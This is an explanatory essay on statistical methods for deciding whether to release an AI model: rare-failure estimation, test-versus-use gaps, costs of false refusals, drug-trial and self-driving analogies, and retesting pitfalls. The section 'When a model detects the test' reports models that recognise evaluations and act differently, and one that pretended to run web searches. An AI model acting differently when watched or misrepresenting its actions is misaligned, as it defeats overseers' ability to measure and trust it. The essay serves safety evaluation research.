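Suppose the altered model fails 10% of the time, and each failure is 10,000 times as likely as it is under the original model. About 100 of 1,000 responses would be failures, each with a weight of 1/10,000. The estimated failure rate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling from the original model would take about 100,000 responses to produce a single failure.

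Angell and colleagues make the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations to push it towards harmful responses. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. More seriously, it estimates the risk for only one fixed request at a time. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million, but 28% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

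Larger reductions in computation are possible for rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the altered model by changing its weights. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method needed on average over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. The researchers could check the true probabilities because the events depended on particular tokens (words or parts of words) appearing in the output. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Even for the smaller one, GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates fell only within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. That's impressive for events this rare, but such an estimate could show that a model meets the limit only if its true rate were far below it.

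Errors that nobody can detect are more worrying. Suppose the altered model almost never reproduces half of the original model's types of failure, and those types account for half of its failures. The sample will probably contain none of them, and the estimate will then be half the true rate. The sample's weights can still look stable, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stable weights don't guarantee that the sample covers failures nobody has observed. Underestimating the failure rate is the dangerous error in a safety test because it can lead to a false approval.

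Importance sampling also works on prompts. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated variations of school maths problems and found that failures clustered on particular inputs. In one template, 82% of a model's errors occurred with a single value, the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which inputs caused failures and sampled them more often, which cut the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. But the method needs some observed failures before it can start learning, and a developer who has never seen a failure has none to give it. The study also left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to measure.

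### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing the path to it into more common steps. For a harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000, a researcher can define five stages of increasing severity, each reached by 1 in 10 cases from the stage before. At every stage, the researcher keeps the worst cases, makes variations of them and measures what fraction reach the next stage. Multiplying the five fractions gives the probability of the harm.

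Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SCARCE* that this method needs about 100,000 samples for an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while ordinary sampling needs 10 million for a typical error of 10%. That comparison overstates the method's advantage a little if the aim is certification, because the zero-failure rule needs only about 300,000 clean tests at that rate, three times as many as the method. However, a precise estimate would also let many more safe models pass.

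The method needs a score that shows how close a harmless response came to being harmful. Wang and colleagues derive theirs from the internal activations of a safety classifier and correct it using labelled examples. For one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), their average error was 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. For another type, the error was about 42% until they redid the correction with new labels. Their mathematical guarantee limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy it. A release decision needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

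Parulekar and Liu (2026) report in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling over prompts often finds no triggering input for the rarest events, so it estimates their probability as zero. They instead apply splitting to a model's activations, which makes zero estimates less likely but requires an assumption about how those activations are distributed. Their tests used transformers with one to four layers. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote the endings of stories from a tiny model, favouring changes that made the stories harder to read. This let them measure probabilities orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling could with the same number of generated tokens. When Yang and colleagues tried that approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none of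 them.

One of these methods works on commercial models without access to their internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to find prompts that make a model write extremely long responses, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. Splitting works by raising a score in steps, which is easy for response length but not for most serious harms. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and the researchers say their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

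The savings are real, but so far researchers have shown them mostly on small models or narrow behaviours, where they could check the answer. A release rule built on these methods would replace the simple assumption that tests are independent with several assumptions that are harder to check.

### When tests differ from use

A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If a model fails only on a kind of request that the test leaves out, it will pass a test of any size. So the pipeline's guarantee depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as the test.

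Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is partly by design, because the benchmarks imitate attacks and most users aren't attackers. The benchmark prompts might closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. The mismatch with ordinary queries can also cause a model to be wrongly refused deployment, if it fails on contrived prompts that hardly anyone would send.

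OpenAI has tried to close this gap by testing new models on old conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last response and had the new model write another. Over three releases, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour correlated strongly with the rates after release (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

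A bigger sample would not have fixed the simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Under a limit of 5 in 100,000, a million simulated conversations would have been enough to approve a model whose real rate was seven times the limit. Ten million would only have made the wrong estimate look more certain. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they think better engineering can reduce. Sample size is still a problem for very rare harms, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

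### When a model detects the test

A model may also behave differently in tests because it can detect them. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests and about 5% of real conversations. The rate for the researchers' simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

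Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate, and a model fails 0.1% of the time when it detects a test but 2% of the time in use. By the table above, it passes the 299-test version 74% of the time and the 628-test version 97% of the time. The larger test makes a false approval more likely because it measures the wrong failure rate more accurately. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences, which could instead lead to a false refusal.

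It is still unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, because the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, but it also cites work on open reasoning models in which similar changes had small effects at most. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

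According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The evaluator would have needed a test that the model couldn't recognise, or a way to look inside the model, because repeating the same test would not have helped. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

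## What a false refusal costs and how strict the test should be

The Seldonian framework assumes that refusing to deploy a model is safe, and Chittepu and colleagues leave the practitioner to decide what to use instead. They mention going back to a base model as one option, but that model may never have passed a safety test. The assumption can be false if the fallback causes harm.

The meaning of "safe" depends on how the user defines g. In the insulin experiments, g was the increase in low blood sugar compared with the physician's current settings, so "safe" only meant no worse than those settings. Keeping the current settings gives a g of 0 by definition, even for a patient whose current treatment causes dangerous lows every week.

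When the harm limit is absolute, a refusal can break it by leaving in use a base model that exceeds the limit. In the chatbot example, where the limit is 10% harmful responses, suppose the base model's true rate is 15% and the candidate's is 9.5%. With 1,000 test responses, the candidate fails the safety test about 85% of the time. At a million chatbot responses a month, each refusal leads to about 55,000 more harmful responses a month than a release would, but the pipeline still records the refusal as safe.

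A developer can check for this by running the fallback through the same test. If the fallback also fails, neither product has been shown to be safe, and it makes little sense to prefer the older one automatically.

### Four costs of a false refusal

The most obvious loss is the benefit users would have had from the new model, and this loss grows the longer the refusal lasts. Users may lose almost nothing if the model is held back for a week while someone collects more safety data, but they can lose most of its value if it is held back for years.

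Harm from the fallback is a separate cost, and it is easy to overlook because it predates the decision. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, nearly all in crashes with human drivers at the wheel. Someone who keeps a safer automated car off the road is choosing to let that death rate continue, although no one will blame the decision for any particular crash. An estimate of the total cost has to count these deaths only once, either as harm from the fallback or as a benefit forgone.

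A refusal also prevents people from learning how the model behaves in use. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) point out in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the risks of a drug often become known only after it is on the market. The same is probably true of rare failures of AI models. A chatbot that gives a billion responses a day produces the 3 million needed to test a limit of 1 in a million in about four minutes. But the failures happen to real users, and they are useful as evidence only if someone notices them.

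Finally, some users will switch to a less careful competitor after a refusal. Suppose a candidate gives harmful responses 8% of the time, the fallback 12% and the competitor's model 20%. If 30% of users switch, the average rate across all users is 14.4%, compared with 8% if the developer had released the candidate and kept those users. The share who will switch is hard to estimate in advance, and a developer who wants to release has a reason to guess high. If every developer reasons this way, all of them may lower their standards because of what they expect from the others.

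### The break-even rule

Let B be the benefit of releasing a safe model and H the net harm of releasing an unsafe one, both compared with leaving the fallback in use. If p is the probability that the model is unsafe, given all the evidence, a release gains B with probability 1 − p and loses H with probability p. Releasing is better on average when

(1 − p) × B > p × H, which gives p < B / (B + H).

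This p applies to one particular model, while δ applies to the whole pipeline. To get from one to the other, someone has to estimate what share of candidates are unsafe before testing. Releasing the models that pass is then better than never releasing any if

false approval rate < power × (safe share / unsafe share) × B / H.

The table assumes 80% power.

| Harm of an unsafe release | Release if p is below | Highest false approval rate, if half the candidates are unsafe | Highest false approval rate, if 90% are unsafe |
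|---|---|---|---|
| H = 10 × B | 9.1% | 8% | 0.9% |
| H = 100 × B | 1% | 0.8% | 0.09% |
| H = 10,000 × B | 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.0009% |

The common choice of 5% is strict enough when H is 10 times B and half the candidates are safe. It is far too lenient if most candidates are unsafe or the possible harm is much larger. The best cut-off is also stricter than those in the table, because a model that barely passes is more likely to be unsafe than the average model that passes.

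The test can be made much stricter without failing more safe models if the developer can collect more safety data. Going from the top row to the bottom one cuts the permitted false approval rate a thousandfold, but by the sample-size formula, keeping the power at 80% takes only about 4.2 times as much data. If the developer can't get more data, the power would fall from 80% to about 6%, and almost every safe model would fail.

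### Error rates for drug trials

Drug regulators have the same problem, and economists have tried to solve it using real estimates of B and H. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of approval. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what that chance should be for drugs treating 25 of the leading causes of death in the United States. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a cost to each kind of error and a probability to each state of the world, to find the trial design with the lowest expected cost.

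They consider a trial with two equal groups, in which the drug either has no benefit but does have side effects, or improves the patients' outcome by an eighth of a standard deviation. Both possibilities start at 50%. The cost of approving a useless drug is 0.07 per patient, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. This figure comes from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010 and reflects the average harm from medical treatment. The cost of rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease:

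severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the disease).

A larger trial makes both errors rarer but harms patients in other ways. If the drug is useless, more participants suffer its side effects. If it works, everyone with the disease waits longer for it. Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from that delay at 4% of the harm from a wrongful rejection for every 1,000 patients in each group.

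| Disease | Severity | Best number of patients per group | Best false approval rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The best rate was above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and below it for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures, such as 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These still fall on both sides of 2.5%, so the conclusion didn't change.

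The formula behind these numbers is

best false approval rate = Φ(ln(R) / d − d / 2),

where R is the cost of a false refusal divided by the cost of a false approval, and d is the expected result for a drug that works, measured in standard errors. For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 and d about 2.8. For prostate cancer they are about 0.7 and 4.3.

The two headline results have different causes under the formula. If both errors were equally harmful, the best rate for the prostate cancer trial would still be about 1.5%. The test is strict almost entirely because the trial is large. With 2,414 patients per group, it can keep both error rates low, whereas a conventional trial with 80% power would have only about 1,000 per group. For pancreatic cancer, the best rate would be about 8% if both errors were equally harmful. It rises from there to 27.9% because rejecting a drug that works is so much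 worse than approving one that doesn't.

With a cut-off of 27.9%, about 22% of approved drugs for pancreatic cancer would be useless, compared with 3% under a conventional trial with 80% power. A drug that only just reached the cut-off would be about 91% likely to be useless, since the break-even rule gives 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07). Under this calculation, it should still be approved because dying patients lose little by trying it.

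That recommendation depends on how much harm is assigned to each error, and the harm assigned to a false refusal looks too high. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it equal to the severity of the disease, which in effect assumes that a drug that works removes the disease's entire burden. Few cancer drugs come close to that. If the drug removed a tenth of the burden, the two errors would do about equal harm, and the best false-approval rate for a trial of the same size would be about 8%. The starting probability matters just as much. If the chance that the drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and the trial would approve more than half of all useless drugs.

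I still consider it established that one error rate can't be right for every disease. In practice the FDA can depart from 2.5% and accept a higher risk of failure for patients who have run out of options, as UCLA Anderson Review describes. Under the agency's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), success criteria for a Bayesian trial could also minimise expected loss, including the loss from not approving a drug that works. Viscusi and Zeckhauser nevertheless think the agency gives too much weight to the harm it causes by approving drugs and too little to the harm it causes by rejecting them, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

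### Asking patients about the costs

Another way to estimate the harm from a wrong decision is to ask the people it would affect. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks. Its example was a device that, if it worked, would give an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. The device would also raise the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 percentage points.

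Based on the survey answers, a false approval was about 3.5 times as bad as a false refusal. With that ratio and 600 patients per group, the best trial design had a false approval rate of 3.2% and a power of 83.2%, close to the conventional 2.5% and 80%. The 27.9% rate for pancreatic cancer therefore comes from an extreme case and can't support a general claim that tests are ten times too strict.

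Small changes in the device's benefit had large effects on the best rate. If the device added 0.8 years of life instead of a full year, the best rate fell to 0.4%, and at 0.7 years the device wasn't worth testing. The best decision also depended on patients' tolerance for risk. For the more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a heart device, the best rate was 9.4%. The more cautious group would have been worse off with the device even if it worked, so for them the best decision was to reject it without a trial. Manufacturers of heart devices helped to pay for the study and employed several of its authors, but the method doesn't seem to have produced the answer that would suit the manufacturers best.

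An AI company usually releases the same model to everybody, so it has to choose one threshold for people who would want very different ones. A doctor, by contrast, can offer a device to one patient and not to another.

### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

The best-known estimate of the harm a strict safety test can do comes from automated driving. In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the US think tank RAND simulated 500 possible futures for US road deaths. In one, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and by 2035 they are about 90% safer. In another, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000.

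The difference is 520,000 lives, and in none of the 500 futures did waiting save more lives in the long term. Much of this follows from an assumption that cars improve by driving, so that keeping them off the road also keeps them from getting safer. Kalra thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a public backlash after one bad crash could stop the whole industry. (Kalra's spouse ran a company that developed automated vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said it had no influence on the work.)

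Neither scenario has happened. Consumers could not buy such cars in 2020, but companies began running driverless taxis in a few cities. The largest US operator, Waymo (2026), reported that across 220 million miles its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. By September the total was 271 million miles, and the reduction in injury crashes was still 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

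An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a reduction of 68%, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

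These comparisons have weaknesses. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on automated cars are harder to sort through than data on human drivers, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Deaths are also too rare to compare. US roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three in 271 million miles.

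Still, the data support one part of the RAND argument. A rule that required near-perfection before any public use would have kept these cars off the road, and the injuries they seem to have prevented would have happened. The data give less support to the other part, because Waymo's cars appear to have become far safer than human drivers without mass sales, and years before 2035. If a small fleet can provide enough experience, regulators can be strict about general sale and lose less than the simulation suggests.

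### The case for a strict test

Some harms are permanent. About 106 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, and the outcry led Congress to strengthen the FDA's powers (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019). A developer can correct a false refusal by releasing the model later, though people who needed it in the meantime will have lost something. After a false approval, the outcome depends on whether anyone can withdraw the product in time.

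Suppose a safe model would bring a benefit of 1 a month for two years, and an unsafe one would do a net harm of 10 a month. If the developer would notice the problem and withdraw the model after a month, B is 24 and H is 10, so release makes sense if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 71%. If the developer instead publishes the same model's weights and can't take them back, H is 240 and the threshold falls to 9%.

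Harm to third parties is a different kind of reason for a stricter test. Patients with pancreatic cancer can be harmed by either error, so it seems right that the threshold should depend on what they want. But if a chatbot helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients suffer even though they had no say in the chatbot's release and may not have benefited from it. The break-even rule adds up everyone's gains and losses, so it would allow a release that saves 100 million users a little time and kills a few strangers, provided the total was positive. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can give harm to third parties extra weight in H, or set a separate limit on it. This objection is weaker when the fallback also harms third parties, as human drivers do when they hit pedestrians.

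The strongest argument for strictness, in my view, is that nobody knows H for the most capable AI models. Suppose there is a 90% chance that H is 10 times B and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times B. The average value of H is then 1,009 times B, and the model should be released only if the chance that it's unsafe is below 0.1%. Someone who used only the most likely value of H would set the threshold at 9.1%, about 90 times too high.

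If we apply this argument to every remote risk, no test could ever justify a release, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a sufficiently large disaster would dominate the average. B is uncertain too, and could be very large for a model that might help to cure a common disease. There is no formula for deciding which remote possibilities to take seriously, and I suspect that much of the disagreement about how strict AI companies should be comes from people making that decision differently.

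### The value of waiting

The break-even rule compares releasing a model now with never releasing it. Often there is a third option, which is to wait for more evidence and then decide.

Take a model with a B of 100, an H of 1,000 and a 5% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000, or 45 on average, so the rule favours release. Now suppose that a six-month delay would cost 10% of the benefit but would show for certain whether the model is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 90, or 85.5, nearly twice as much. In general, if a delay costs c and settles the question, releasing immediately is better only when

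p < c / (c + H).

In this example, the threshold for immediate release falls from 9.1% to about 1%. A developer can therefore believe a model is probably worth releasing and still have a good reason to hold it back.

Waiting has this value only if the evidence arrives. If six months pass and nobody learns anything, the developer faces the same decision with a tenth of the benefit gone, and releasing the model is worth 35.5 instead of 45. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile if the chance of a clear answer is above 19%. That threshold is lower when delay loses less of the benefit. For a dying patient, delay may lose so much that even a guaranteed answer wouldn't justify waiting.

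Whether a refusal produces evidence depends heavily on what happens while it lasts. In the insulin simulation, the patient kept trying different settings, so every day of waiting produced useful data, whereas a car that isn't driven produces none. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a RAND press release, cites earlier work which found that it would take decades or longer to prove automated cars safe by test driving them before release.

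AI models fall in between. Developers can replay old conversations, run more tests and study a model's internals without releasing it, and a limited release can provide some evidence from real use. But another six months of the same test won't help if the model detects the test, or if the harm is so rare that the extra samples will almost certainly contain none. A developer who refuses to release such a model "until it is proven safe" should say what evidence would count as proof and how anyone could obtain it. If there is no answer, the refusal is permanent and forgoes all of B.

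## Trying again after a refusal

After a refusal, a developer can collect more safety data, train and test another candidate, or change the constraint. Any of these can lead to a release, but each can also raise the false approval rate above δ.

The best choice depends on why the pipeline refused, which the output doesn't show. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial by the framework's developers, lists explaining refusals as an open problem. In the chatbot example, where the limit is 10% harmful responses, a test average of 8.7% suggests there was too little data, while 14% suggests the model is unsafe. But a developer who has seen the test scores may let them influence the next candidate, even unintentionally, which would make the same data a weaker test of that candidate. Developers can avoid this by looking for the cause in the candidate data instead.

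### Testing again on fresh data

After a refusal, according to UMass, the next run must use entirely new data in its safety test. Each run then meets the constraint on its own, but the risk still adds up across runs. Suppose a developer tests ten candidates that are all at the harm limit, or just far enough over it to count as unsafe. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one false approval is

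1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

After 14 candidates, the chance that an unsafe one has passed is more than half. Each test worked as promised, but the developer kept testing until a candidate passed, and nobody calculated a δ for that whole procedure.

The 40% figure is a worst case. Retesting is most dangerous when training keeps producing candidates only slightly over the limit. A chatbot with a true harm rate of 11% passes a test of 1,000 responses only about 0.5% of the time, so ten such candidates have about a 5% chance of producing a false approval. Retraining may also produce a model that is safe.

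A developer might also retest the same candidate, believing the first result was bad luck. The table compares three ways to use 10,000 fresh samples on one model whose harm scores have a standard deviation of 1. The safe model has a safety margin of 0.02.

| Use of the 10,000 samples | Safe model passes | Model barely over the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ten tests of 1,000, each at a δ of 5% | 82% | 40% |
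| Up to ten tests of 1,000, each at a δ of 0.5% | 23% | 5% |
| One test of 10,000 at a δ of 5% | 64% | 5% |

Repeated testing helps safe models pass after a refusal, but mostly by making the test easier for every model to pass, including unsafe ones. At the same false approval rate, one large test is far better than ten small ones at identifying safe models.

The developer has to plan the large test in advance. If the developer instead adds new samples to the old ones after each failure and tests the combined data at 5% every time, the false approval rate rises to about 8% with two equal batches and about 17% with ten. Group sequential tests allow developers to check data as they arrive by dividing δ among the planned checks. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (2024) uses e-processes, a newer tool related to the e-values in the next section, to stop early without losing the guarantee.

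A developer can divide δ among several tests. One who uses all 5% on the first test can run a second only by admitting that the overall error rate may be close to 10%. Running the first test at 4% instead leaves 1% for another attempt, and takes only about 9% more data for the same power.

### Reusing the safety data

Fresh data can be expensive, especially if people have to label it, so developers are tempted to reuse the old safety data. But if they do, the next candidate may depend on the data used to test it.

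In an extreme case, a developer reads the harmful responses from a failed test and trains the model not to give them. On the same 1,000 prompts, the rate of harmful responses might fall from 12% to 6%, and the model would pass easily. On new prompts, the rate might still be 11.5%. Because the developer used the test data for training, the upper confidence bound calculated from those data is not valid for new prompts.

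Reusing test data can also mislead people who never train on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records kept back for testing. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label, all random, so no model could predict the label more than 50% of the time. The analyst looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in the training data and kept only those that the holdout data confirmed. A model built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on both datasets, because checking each attribute against the holdout data had selected attributes that looked useful there by luck.

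### Revealing only pass or fail

A simple way to limit this problem is to tell the developer only whether each candidate passed. A pass-or-fail answer reveals very little about the safety data, and it is possible to count everything the developer could do with it.

Suppose the developer may try up to ten candidates on the same safety data and must stop at the first pass. Each later test happens only if every earlier candidate failed, so there is only one possible history before each test. The developer's strategy therefore determines at most ten candidates, whatever the safety data contain. If each test has at most a δ/10 chance of a false approval, the total chance of a false approval is at most δ. This holds even though the tests share data, because the chance that at least one test gives a false approval can't exceed the sum of their individual chances.

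If approvals continue, there are more possible histories. The second candidate can depend on whether the first one passed, which makes two possible second tests. There are four possible third tests and eight possible fourth tests. Over T rounds the total is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1.

A developer runs only T of these tests, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the correction has to cover them all. Dwork and colleagues use the same kind of counting to prove a guarantee for SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout data and stops after a set number of positive answers. The table applies this counting to ten rounds, with a total δ of 5% and 80% power.

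| When testing on the dataset stops | Possible tests | δ for each test | Safety data needed, compared with a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first pass | 10 | 0.5% | 1.9 times |
| At the second pass | 55 | 0.09% | 2.5 times |
| After ten rounds, whatever the results | 1,023 | 0.005% | 3.6 times |

Reusing one dataset for ten rounds takes surprisingly little data. The dataset needs to be 3.6 times the usual size, which is less than a fifth of what ten rounds on fresh data could take. Fresh data would also need a correction, and at δ/10 each round would take 1.9 times the usual sample, or up to 19 times in total.

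Reusing a dataset also means that if it happens to contain unusually difficult prompts, ten similar candidates may all fail for the same reason, whereas fresh data would give each a new chance. The correction also assumes that nobody reveals anything except whether a candidate passed, and an engineer breaks that assumption by mentioning that one "only just failed".

### Answering more detailed questions

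Developers usually want to know a model's score too. The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues can provide one while limiting what anyone learns about the holdout data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, makes a noisy comparison between a model's average score on the training data and its average on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the developer already knew. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

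In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. In another experiment, where 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, it still let the analyst find a good model.

In theory, the number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of them reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, notes that the number of "bad" hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the sample size. For a developer with a few candidates, the constants in the proof are a bigger obstacle. The formula in the 2015 paper requires about 41 million samples to answer ten questions to within 5 percentage points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those constants for direct use, and their experiments worked with much less protection.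 But those experiments can't justify a release rule that promises a specific δ.

### Less wasteful corrections

Dividing δ equally among all possible tests is safe but wasteful, because most of those tests will never happen. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) developed better corrections for medical software, where test datasets are often small. Several of the researchers worked at the FDA.

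The first simulations used no correction. The developer had 100 test records and tried 50 changes to a model that was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer saw only whether each change passed, but kept going in any direction that had passed. With each test at a δ of 10%, at least one inferior change passed in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the model's AUC appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 in the tests, but it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.) All the corrected procedures kept the chance of approving an inferior change to about 10% or less.

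The researchers then simulated a developer who retrained a model as new data arrived, so most of the changes were improvements. The simulation used 800 test records and up to 15 tests. For 15 rounds, dividing δ equally among the 32,767 possible tests gives each about 0.0003%.

| Correction | Average number of changes approved |
|---|---|
| Equal division of δ | 2 |
| Recycling δ after each approval | 4.5 |
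| Recycling, and allowing for similarity between successive models | 5 |
| Recycling, and allowing for similarity to a plan written in advance | 5.5 |

Recycling means that when a model passes, its share of δ goes to later tests. This doesn't raise the chance of making at least one false approval. If the approved model was acceptable, approving it was not a mistake, so its share of δ is still available. If it wasn't acceptable, at least one false approval has already happened, and later ones don't change that.

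Testing two nearly identical models carries less risk than testing two unrelated ones, because similar models tend to pass or fail together. In the last method, the developer specifies in advance how the model would be updated if nobody looked at the test results. The closer the real updates stay to that plan, the smaller the correction. A developer who followed the plan exactly would need to correct for about 15 tests instead of 32,767.

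With the last method, the final model had an average AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.75 under equal division. The methods ranked in the same order on hospital data, where the task was to predict dangerous drops in blood pressure, but the differences were smaller. The evidence is limited to small prediction models, but it suggests that a large share of the false refusals under a simple correction can be avoided without accepting more false approvals.

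### Gradual decline through successive approvals

Counting tests correctly doesn't help if the standard loosens with each release. Many release rules compare a new model with the current one and allow it to be slightly worse on some measures, perhaps because it is cheaper or better at something else. If each update can raise a chatbot's harm rate by half a percentage point, the rate can go from 8% to 13% in ten updates, even if every test is accurate.

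Drug researchers call this "bio-creep". An earlier paper by the same lead author, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019), examined how it could affect medical software by simulating a company that kept proposing changes to a diagnostic model. An update could lower the model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) by up to 5 percentage points if it improved the other. Each proposal made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better. The measure that got worse alternated, so any two updates in a row left the model worse on both.

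| Approval policy | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 0.788 | 0.787 |
| Compare with the latest approved model | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Compare with the original model | 0.779 | 0.778 |
| Compare with every approved model, and limit bad approvals | 0.778 | 0.781 |

The policy that compared each update with the latest approved model approved about nine updates on average, and they lowered each measure by roughly 7 points. The tests used newly collected data, so fresh data doesn't prevent bio-creep.

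Comparing with the original model worked well here, but it can lose later improvements. In a simulation where the proposals improved at first and then alternated between better and worse, that policy ended at about 0.75 on both measures, while the stricter policy ended at about 0.80.

The stricter policy is slower to approve good updates. In a third simulation, the company retrained its model on growing data and most proposals were improvements. All the policies that allowed updates ended at about 0.95 or 0.96 on both measures, but average sensitivity over the whole period was 0.825 under the stricter policy and 0.922 under the policy that approved every update. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies control bio-creep without greatly reducing the approval of good updates. The models' final performance supports this, but patients treated in the meantime under the stricter policy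 would have had a less sensitive test.

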